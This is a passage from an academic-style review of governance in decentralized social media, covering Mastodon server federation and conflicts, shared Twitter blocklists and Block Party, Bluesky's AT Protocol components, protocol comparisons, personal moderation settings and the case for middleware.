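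The correction strengthens Jhaver, Frey and Zhang's argument that units have to prove their worth when members can easily leave, because Mastodon users can leave a server and keep most of their audience. One person Hwang and colleagues interviewed left a server after its administrator signed all members up to a marketing service, without their explicit consent, to ask them for donations.

But exit works worst in an emergency. The old server has to send out the redirection, so people can't bring their followers with them if their server suddenly disappears or its administrator suspends them. Competition also depends on public information about how well units perform, a condition that Jhaver and colleagues take from Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren. Mastodon meets this condition poorly. Kissane and Kazemi found no repository of data on how servers are governed. Newcomers get little help in comparing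 servers, so many choose one before they know what would make them leave it.

### Conflict between servers

In 2019 Gab, a social network associated with the far right, adapted Mastodon's code and tried to join the fediverse. Nobody had the power to expel it, but the administrators of many servers blocked it. This cut Gab's users off from much of the network, though they could still talk to one another.

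The paper's five dimensions all describe relations between levels, so they don't capture Gab's loss of access to other servers at its own level. Gab's autonomy and its authority over its users stayed the same.

Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, divided administrators more. When Meta announced in 2023 that Threads would use ActivityPub, some administrators signed the Anti-Meta Fedipact, a pledge to block any server Meta owned. Threads attracted more than 100 million sign-ups in its first week, whereas Mastodon had peaked at about 2.5 million monthly active users. Supporters of the pledge worried that Meta would collect their members' data. Others replied that posts could reach Meta anyway through servers that stayed connected to it, and the administrator of mastodon.world hoped that connecting to Threads would raise Mastodon's profile. Threads is also hard to place in the paper's scheme of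 levels, because it is a company-run platform with its own top level, but Mastodon administrators can accept or block it like any other server.

Administrators share information about whom to block. A group of queer women and femmes started the hashtag #Fediblock to warn others about abusive people and servers, and volunteers maintain lists that an administrator can import. A list saves work, but it also gives its compilers power over servers whose administrators never agreed to it. Moderators told Roth and Lai that they found it difficult to judge an accusation without seeing the behaviour themselves. One interviewee warned that malicious people could also circulate lists of marginalised groups they wanted to silence.

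Jhaver, Frey and Zhang address relations between units under within-level variation, one of their four categories. In the preprint, they develop several dimensions of this variation, including "lateral dependence", which is how far units depend on one another. They rate Mastodon's lateral dependence "formalized" and observe that servers are largely defined by their choice of partners. They also recommend mediation and arbitration for disputes between communities.

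That answers the charge of oversight, but the lateral dimensions are much less precise than the vertical ones. Jhaver and colleagues also label Wikipedia's language editions "formalized" because articles on the same subject link to each other across languages, which has little in common with a server's power to cut off another server's members. They separate autonomy, authority and support in relations between levels. The same distinctions could apply between units, showing which servers can sanction others, which can refuse, and which help others.

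### Mastodon as a covenant

Gehl and Zulli, in *The digital covenant* (2024), use a different idea from federalism, the covenant, to explain why servers act together. The word "federal" comes from *foedus*, Latin for a treaty or covenant. They analysed survey data, developers' discussions and codes of conduct, and took part in the network. In their reading, Mastodon rests on a mutual commitment among separate groups to live by a shared ethical code, which they contrast with the contract that a corporate platform makes with its users.

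This explains the response to Gab better than the five dimensions do. Administrators could see Gab as violating the commitments that made them partners and deny it membership for that reason, without being ordered to. Mastodon also has a literal covenant, a short set of commitments that servers must accept before the project will list them for newcomers. These include active moderation against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia. But an unlisted server can still belong to the network and exchange posts, so the covenant governs only which servers the project recommends.

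The covenant reading fits Threads less well, because administrators with similar values disagreed about what those values required. It may also overstate how much servers agree on other matters. Many Mastodon users expect people to put political posts behind a content warning. Administrators in Uruguay and moderators of a Persian-language server told Spencer-Smith and Tomaz that they regarded such habits as North American or European and didn't enforce them. According to IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, some Black newcomers were warned for posting about racism without a content warning.

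### Governance frictions

Hwang and colleagues use "governance frictions" to mean incompatibilities that arise when a decision serving one community's goals undermines another's. They interviewed 23 fediverse users, 14 of them administrators, between October 2023 and March 2024. Because the interviews concerned privacy and most participants lived in North America, the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of friction exist than of how common each kind is.

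Some conflicts between servers come from values, as when one server permits abuse that another forbids. Others come from security. If a server lets anyone register without checks, spammers can use it to reach people on better-protected servers. Differences in software cause trouble even between people who agree. One participant, using a program called Friendica, reposted a message that its author had marked private on Mastodon. The author was furious, but Friendica had not shown the label, and ActivityPub has no common definition of "private".

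Blocking a server is reasonable when it tolerates harassment. But blocking does little to help two friendly servers with incompatible privacy settings, and it can punish a server for being attacked. In October 2026, for example, intruders used many compromised accounts on the TechHub server to send spam. TechHub's administrators couldn't simply ban all the accounts, because they belonged to legitimate users (Hof, 2026, *Fediverse Report*).

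To look for alternatives, Hwang, Rollins and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Together*, held four online workshops in June and July 2025. The 24 participants included administrators, moderators, developers and organisers. Each session began with the lobster fishermen of Maine, who belong to rival harbour groups but share information and punish those who break common rules. Participants then invented a conflict between servers and discussed how they would ideally resolve it. From these discussions and 13 follow-up interviews, the researchers identified six challenges:

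- Outsiders can't see how a server makes decisions. Participants proposed a label, like the nutrition facts on food, that would set out its rules, moderation process and leadership.
- Warnings about other servers often lack evidence. A shared bulletin could collect incidents with their context.
- Publishing such information can expose people to harassment. Servers could share the details only within "trust bubbles", groups of servers that trust one another.
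- Administrators have few options between full contact and a block. One participant suggested a "ladder of engagement", on which a server would earn closer contact over time.
- Shared tools might make all servers alike, so communities should be able to adapt what they borrow.
- Overworked moderators may not adopt another tool. Participants wanted new functions built into software they already use, and some thought regular calls between moderators would be a good start.

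The researchers drew three design principles from these ideas. Modularity means describing a server's governance in standard parts that others can compare. Forkability means a community can copy another's arrangements and change them. Polycentricity here means a server can belong to several overlapping trust bubbles, each for a different purpose.

These proposals came from people already committed to the fediverse, and the workshops did not test whether they would work. One participant imagined a trust bubble that would agree on minimum rules and remove servers that failed to enforce them. Such a group would be a new level above its members, as Jhaver, Frey and Zhang anticipated when they wrote that linked units might form federations of their own. The paper's vertical dimensions would then apply, including how much autonomy each server kept from the group and whether it could vote on the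 group's rules.

### Moderation during Mastodon's growth

Mastodon's monthly active users rose from about 300,000 to 2.5 million in the two months after Musk bought Twitter, then fell to 1.4 million by the end of January 2023. To find out how moderators coped, Spencer-Smith and Tomaz conducted eight interviews, seven with people who ran or moderated servers and one with a representative of IFTAS. The servers ranged from Khiar, with 299 registered users in October 2023, to mastodon.world, with 178,791.

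Large general servers struggled most. Mastodon.uno, the biggest Italian one, gained 10,000 users in two days after press coverage. At the peak, its new users published ten messages a second, and for two or three months the moderators did not remove posts that broke the rules. Several servers restricted registration. Colorid.es, a Brazilian server for LGBTQ+ people, paused registration for half an hour after every twentieth application in a day. Most servers found more volunteers, and mastodon.uno doubled its team from five moderators to ten.

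Smaller servers with a particular focus had an easier time. Sanctions did not increase on openbiblio.social, a server for German-speaking library workers, perhaps because many members know each other as colleagues. Moderating mastodon.world grew harder even after the influx ended, because reports about the war in Gaza took much longer to assess than reports of spam.

The study's evidence comes from the people who run the servers, not from their members. All seven servers also survived, so the study may understate the strain of running one. Kissane and Kazemi note that fediverse servers have often collapsed because of overwork, lack of money or failed governance. The autonomy that Jhaver and colleagues rated high is therefore also a burden. A subreddit's moderators can leave hosting and some site-wide abuse to Reddit, but Mastodon's administrators have to find their own help.

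### Harms that one server can't stop

Good local moderation is not enough against abuse organised across many servers. Roth and Lai compared the moderation tools of 12 centralised and federated platforms and held group interviews with 32 developers, moderators and researchers, concentrating on spam and coordinated manipulation. Each false account in a coordinated campaign may post nothing objectionable, and moderators can recognise the campaign only by comparing many accounts. If those accounts are spread over a hundred servers, each administrator sees only a small part of the pattern. State-backed campaigns can create tens or hundreds of thousands of false accounts a month, far more than volunteers can check by hand.

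In early 2024 Mastodon also lacked tools that were standard at large companies. Its moderators couldn't block known harmful links or automatically match uploads against known images of child sexual abuse. Jhaver, Frey and Zhang had similarly written in the preprint that communities without a central authority find it harder to deal with networked harassment.

Some of these problems come from a shortage of software and money, which shared services could relieve. Roth and Lai recommend shared responses to the most serious harms, transparent rules for whoever coordinates them, investment in open-source tools, and data sharing between servers. A small server could then use a database of abuse images that it could not compile itself, and an administrator who discovered a spam campaign could alert other servers.

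The main objection to shared services is that they bring back central power. If most servers relied on the same filter, its mistakes would affect most of the network, and its operator would effectively make policy for communities that had chosen independence. Spencer-Smith and Tomaz compare this danger to the "content cartels" of large companies that share moderation databases. The risk is easier to accept for known images of child abuse, which nearly every server prohibits, than for hate speech or misinformation, where communities disagree about the rules. A service that let administrators review its decisions and switch to a competitor would preserve more of their autonomy, but reviewing decisions would take up the volunteer time the service was meant to save.

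Servers also need to coordinate when governments make rules for them. Hof argues that the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act on children's online safety assumes that one organisation controls a network's hosting, registration, apps and algorithm. A federated network has no such organisation, so Hof considers compliance impossible under the current draft. IFTAS (2026) submitted objections in November on behalf of thousands of administrators, moderators and community managers in Europe, who could not easily have presented a common position if each server had responded separately.

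## Twitter blocklists and Bluesky: outside services that users choose

Mastodon users who dislike their server's moderation usually have to move to another server. Twitter users could keep their accounts and subscribe to a shared blocklist, which blocked other accounts for them. Bluesky, a newer network resembling Twitter, also lets its users add outside services.

### How a shared blocklist worked

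Someone who blocked an account on Twitter stopped receiving its messages. This helped against one abuser but not against hundreds acting together, so volunteers built tools for sharing the work. One of them, Block Together, worked as follows:

1. A user logged in with a Twitter account and allowed Block Together to change that account's blocks.
2. The user shared the resulting list by giving out its web address.
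3. Other people subscribed, and Block Together blocked every account on the list for them.
4. When the list's owner blocked somebody else, Block Together did the same for the subscribers.

In 2015 Twitter began letting users export a list of the accounts they had blocked as a file for others to import. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that the file was static, whereas a subscription to a blocklist stayed up to date. Twitter later dropped the feature, according to a developer's note on zonca.dev (2020).

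Volunteers compiled some lists by hand and others with a program. The Good Game Auto Blocker, for example, listed accounts that followed several prominent supporters of Gamergate, a harassment campaign that began in 2014 and mainly targeted women in the video game industry. Such a rule is quick to apply, but it also catches people who follow those accounts out of curiosity or for research. People's personal block lists included accounts that were merely unfunny, because Twitter had no mute button for a long time. Many people later decided against sharing their lists for this reason, as the blog post *Blocking Together* explains.

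In the preprint, Jhaver, Frey and Zhang rated blocklists high for autonomy from both Twitter and users, and low for authority over both and support from both. They rated overlap of jurisdiction high, and membership was cross-cutting because people could subscribe to several lists. In the published article, they call blocklists "a weak form of local administration" because they governed only blocking. A list's operators could not delete a post or ban anyone from Twitter.

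The ratings for relations with users are confusing because a blocklist affected both its subscribers and the people it blocked. Subscribers could leave at any time, so operators had little authority over them. The people it blocked had never signed up for it and had little recourse, which is partly why Jhaver, Frey and Zhang gave blocklists a high rating for autonomy from below. Separate ratings for the two groups would show that operators had some reason to please subscribers but hardly any to listen to the people they blocked.

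The high overlap is also doubtful, because Twitter and the blocklist operators shared a problem more than a set of powers. Both dealt with abusive accounts, but Twitter could suspend an account for everybody, while a list only kept it away from subscribers.

### Subscribers and the people they blocked

For *Online Harassment and Content Moderation* (2018), Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues interviewed Twitter users who subscribed to blocklists and users whom the lists blocked. They found that subscribers still lacked adequate protection from harassment, and that many of the blocked users thought they had been blocked unfairly. People also disagreed about what counted as harassment.

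That disagreement is a good argument for letting people choose between lists, since no single standard would satisfy everyone. During Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, for instance, people argued over whether a list called Repeal Shield was a democratic tool or a regressive one. But the disagreement also makes it hard to say which blocks were mistakes, and interviews can't show how common mistakes were.

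Mistakes were hard to correct. According to the preprint, a list showed which accounts were on it but not why they were there, how they could get off it or who subscribed. Some operators started by copying a popular list, so one person's error could spread to several other lists.

Block Party, a company that later offered an anti-harassment service for Twitter, tried to limit such problems. Its *How we designed block lists to avoid the dragnet effect* gives the example of a friend who blocks freely and offers to share a list of more than 1,000 accounts. Because people's needs differ, the company restricted how its own lists worked.

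### Why the services closed

Jhaver, Frey and Zhang give two reasons for the end of blocklists. They write in one passage of the preprint that changes to Twitter's API broke the blocklists, and in the supplement that growing server costs led the creators to stop supporting them.

There is better evidence that cost was a factor for Block Together. According to zonca.dev, by June 2020 it was short of capacity and had limited the number of subscribers and the length of lists. Twitter didn't introduce its steep API charges until 2023, after the preprint had described blocklists in the past tense. An earlier API change may have contributed, but the preprint doesn't identify one.

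Twitter's 2023 charges for data access ended Block Party's Twitter service. Its founder, the software engineer Tracy Chou, had experienced targeted harassment herself. The service could block everyone who had liked or retweeted an abusive post, and it moved unwanted mentions into a folder for later review. Twitter had supplied the data for free under a contract. Chou told TIME that when the contract expired, Twitter asked for $42,000 a month. She suspected that the company had set its prices for AI developers, who wanted large amounts of training data.

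Block Party (2023) said that its lists would stop working on 31 May and that most other safety tools built on Twitter had already shut down. The company turned to a browser extension that helps people adjust their privacy settings.

Twitter could disable Block Party just by changing the price of access, without overruling any of its decisions about whom to block. The older blocklists were just as vulnerable, because Block Together needed keys issued by Twitter and permission to change users' accounts. Jhaver, Frey and Zhang noted in the preprint that Twitter could eliminate every blocklist with one API change, but they still rated the lists' autonomy from above as high because Twitter did not interfere with individual lists.

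Both observations are correct, but one rating can't express them. Two ratings would be clearer: one for how much the host interferes from day to day, and one for whether a service could survive without the host's cooperation. A Mastodon server scores well on both. A Twitter blocklist had great freedom in its daily work but could not operate if Twitter withdrew access.

### Bluesky's separate parts

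Bluesky's designers tried to reduce this kind of dependence by dividing a social network into parts that different people can run. Its AT Protocol began with a research team at Twitter. *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team later separated from Twitter, formed a company called Bluesky Social and raised venture capital. The developers wanted Bluesky to feel like conventional social media so that newcomers could switch easily.

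When Ana posts on Bluesky, her data server stores the post. A relay collects it along with new posts from other data servers and sends them all out in one stream. The computers behind an app organise that stream into threads and profiles, which Ben sees on his phone. Ben can also add services that select or label posts for him. In 2025 the work was divided like this:

| Part | What it does | Who runs it |
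|---|---|---|
| Data server | Stores a user's posts, likes and follows | Bluesky Social for nearly all users; some groups and individuals run their own |
| Relay | Combines updates from many data servers | Bluesky Social and a few independent operators |
| App | Organises and displays posts | Bluesky Social for most users; others offer alternatives |
| Custom feed | Selects and orders posts for people who add it | Bluesky Social, other organisations and individual users |
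| Labelling service | Attaches labels such as "spam", which subscribers can use to hide posts or add a warning | Bluesky Social, other organisations and individual users |

A feed's maker normally needs a computer that reads the stream of posts and picks some out, such as all those about astronomy. The computer sends the app a list of these posts, and the app displays them. The maker can change the selection rule at any time.

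Bluesky Social still makes the binding moderation decisions for people who use its app. The app always applies the company's labels, whatever other services a user adds. The company can also remove an account from its data servers or, if somebody else hosts the account, stop showing it in the app. No outside labelling service can reverse these decisions.

But other apps don't have to follow them. In August 2025 Bluesky Social blocked access to its app from Mississippi because it objected to the state's age-verification law. It said other services using the protocol might respond differently.

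Some independent operators on Bluesky have expanded beyond a single service. Blacksky began in 2023 as a custom feed for Black users, then added its own moderation, and by 2025 also ran a data server and a relay. A Twitter blocklist could not have grown this way because Twitter owned all the other parts of the system.

Bluesky users can also take their posts and followers to a different data server, whereas Mastodon users have to leave their posts behind. Bluesky accounts can move this way because each has a permanent identifier that doesn't contain the server's name. Most of these identifiers depend on a directory that Bluesky Social set up. In 2025 the company said it would transfer the directory to an independent Swiss association.

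### Feeds and labels on the five dimensions

The blocklist ratings come from the preprint. The Bluesky ratings below are new, though they use the preprint's scale. Jhaver, Frey and Zhang published no ratings for custom feeds, and labelling services appeared only in 2024, after the article.

| Dimension | Custom feeds | Labelling services | Twitter blocklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of jurisdiction | Medium | Medium | High |
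| Cross-cutting membership | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy from above | High | High | High |
| Autonomy from below | High | High | High |
| Authority over above | Low | Low | Low |
| Authority over below | Low | Low | Low |
| Support from above | Low | Low | Low |
| Support from below | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low |

Overlap is medium because outside services and Bluesky Social both rank and label posts, but only Bluesky Social can remove them from its app. Operators' autonomy from below is high because subscribers have no formal say, though they can leave. Operators get free data from the network but usually must arrange their own hosting, and only some get money or volunteer work from their users.

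The columns are almost identical, although the services depend on their hosts to very different degrees. If Bluesky Social closed its relay, the maker of a feed could use another relay or collect posts from data servers directly. Block Party had no such substitute for Twitter's API. But most people see Bluesky's custom feeds through Bluesky Social's app, so if the company removed feeds from it, a maker would lose most of the audience unless those users changed apps.

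### Four protocols compared

Bluesky and Mastodon are both called decentralised, but different people control them. Oshinowo and colleagues, including Amy Zhang, compared the protocols behind Mastodon (ActivityPub) and Bluesky (the AT Protocol) with two others, Nostr and Farcaster. They used protocol documents, media coverage and their own interviews with developers and experts.

They sorted what a protocol must define into architectural components, the essential infrastructure, and interaction components, which shape what users can do and see. They then examined who controlled the components and how one owner could offset another's power. Power over identity, curation and infrastructure was an issue in all four protocols.

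**Identity.** A Mastodon server's administrator can close a member's account. A Nostr user's identity is a pair of cryptographic keys, so no operator can take it away, or restore it if the user loses the private key. Farcaster registers accounts on a blockchain, and Bluesky's identifiers depend mostly on the directory.

Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr differ in who curates posts. Mastodon administrators can filter posts for everyone on their server. Bluesky users can combine feeds and labels from several providers. On Nostr, how posts are displayed depends on the app. Nostr relays store posts and pass them on, and their operators can refuse to carry a post.

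A Mastodon server only has to handle the posts that reach its own members, but an app that shows all of Bluesky has to process everyone's posts, which costs far more. Being allowed to run every part of a network therefore doesn't help people much if they can't afford the computers.

Jhaver, Frey and Zhang's 2023 design space treats the top level as one body, which may have much power or little. Oshinowo and colleagues add to this by dividing the top level into components that may have different owners. A Bluesky user who dislikes a labelling service can replace it and keep the same data server, app and feeds. On Mastodon, one administrator usually controls a member's account, storage and moderation, so a member who objects to the moderation has to change all three.

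But separate components don't spread power much if one company runs most of them. The framework is better at showing where power could be divided than at measuring how much it has been, partly because the study relies on documents and people who build or know the protocols rather than a survey of their users.

### Settings for one person

Many platforms offer personal moderation settings that need no outside provider or community and change only what one user sees. For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 active social media users about such tools. They showed participants simulated versions of three controls: a filter for chosen words, a slider for the level of toxic content and a switch that turned toxicity filtering on or off. Such sliders and switches usually depend on AI that estimates how toxic a post is.

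The researchers paid particular attention to the work of choosing settings. Someone using a word filter has to think of likely insults and update the list when abusers change their spelling. A slider is quicker to set, but people can't tell from a label such as "medium toxicity" which posts will disappear. They can find out by checking what the filter has hidden, but then they may have to read the abuse they wanted to avoid. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues concluded that designers should make these tools more transparent and easier to control.

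They also asked participants what platforms should be responsible for. The question matters because a personal filter protects only the person who uses it. If someone publishes a woman's home address, her settings may hide the post from her but not from people who might turn up at her door.

In the paper's terms, personal settings give users, who are at the bottom level, some authority over what they see. Users gain no authority over moderators or the company, which can still change or remove those settings.

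### The case for middleware

Researchers use the term "middleware" for software that adds features to existing platforms. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues promoted the idea in 2021, giving the example of users choosing their own fact-checking service. In *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, Zuckerman and Brickman (2025) argue that such tools help users who have little power to change a platform and can't leave it without losing their friends. Because each user chooses the filter, middleware also avoids some of the First Amendment problems that arise when American governments regulate speech on platforms.

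Zuckerman and Brickman describe middleware as "a feature request with teeth", since a working tool shows a company what it could offer. Zuckerman's laboratory released a tool, Gobo, that told people why a post had appeared in their feed, and Facebook introduced a similar feature within a month. Zuckerman and Brickman doubt that Facebook copied Gobo but think it may have influenced an existing debate inside the company. They present this only as an anecdote, and Zuckerman has a stake in the subject because he develops middleware.

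Tools differ in whether they do more good than harm. Zuckerman and Brickman compare two by listing who gains and who loses. In their view, Block Party's Twitter service benefited its users, advertisers and probably Twitter, and harmed only harassers. Grayjay, an app that gathers videos from several sites, benefits viewers by removing YouTube's advertisements but deprives YouTube and many video makers of income. YouTube's lawyers have demanded that Grayjay stop.

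The list for Block Party omits people whom users block by mistake. Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues found that many people blocked through the earlier blocklists felt unfairly treated. Their loss may be small compared with the protection a harassed person gains, but an assessment of who benefits should include it.

Middleware also raises privacy concerns because it often needs access to personal data, some of it about people who never installed the tool. Facebook restricted outside access after a personality quiz collected information on 87 million users, which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica then used to target advertisements. Zuckerman and Brickman also mention that Reports+, an app that analyses Instagram accounts, reportedly collects users' login details.

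It is unclear who would pay for the tools that ordinary users need most. Businesses pay for Sprinklr, which analyses their social media activity, and platforms have a reason to welcome it because they receive some of that money in API fees. Individuals expect to pay little or nothing. Tournesol, which recommends YouTube videos based on its users' comparisons, is a research project that accepts donations. Investors are wary of consumer middleware because a platform can block a product, sue its maker or copy its main feature.

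Zuckerman and Brickman propose requiring large platforms to offer an affordable API, with prices tied to what each operation costs the platform. Their proposal would also legally protect certain uses, including privacy tools, accessibility for blind and deaf people, and control over filtering and recommendations. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, would deal with unfair or deceptive products.

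If Twitter had based its price for data on the cost of supplying it, Block Party might have survived, depending on how much its large volume of data cost Twitter to supply. That pricing would have done less for Block Together, which had trouble paying for its own servers. Even with guaranteed access to data, volunteers and small companies would still have to find money for their other costs.

Some developers work without the platform's permission, for example by writing software that operates a website as a person would. Zuckerman's laboratory is trying to do this with a new version of Unfollow Everything, a tool that empties a Facebook feed by unfollowing every account at once. He asked a federal court to stop Meta from blocking it, relying on a part of Section 230 that encourages technology for user control. The court invited him to return once he had working code. If he won, the court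 would recognise the tool as legitimate, but Meta could still withhold API access and make its site harder for the software to use.
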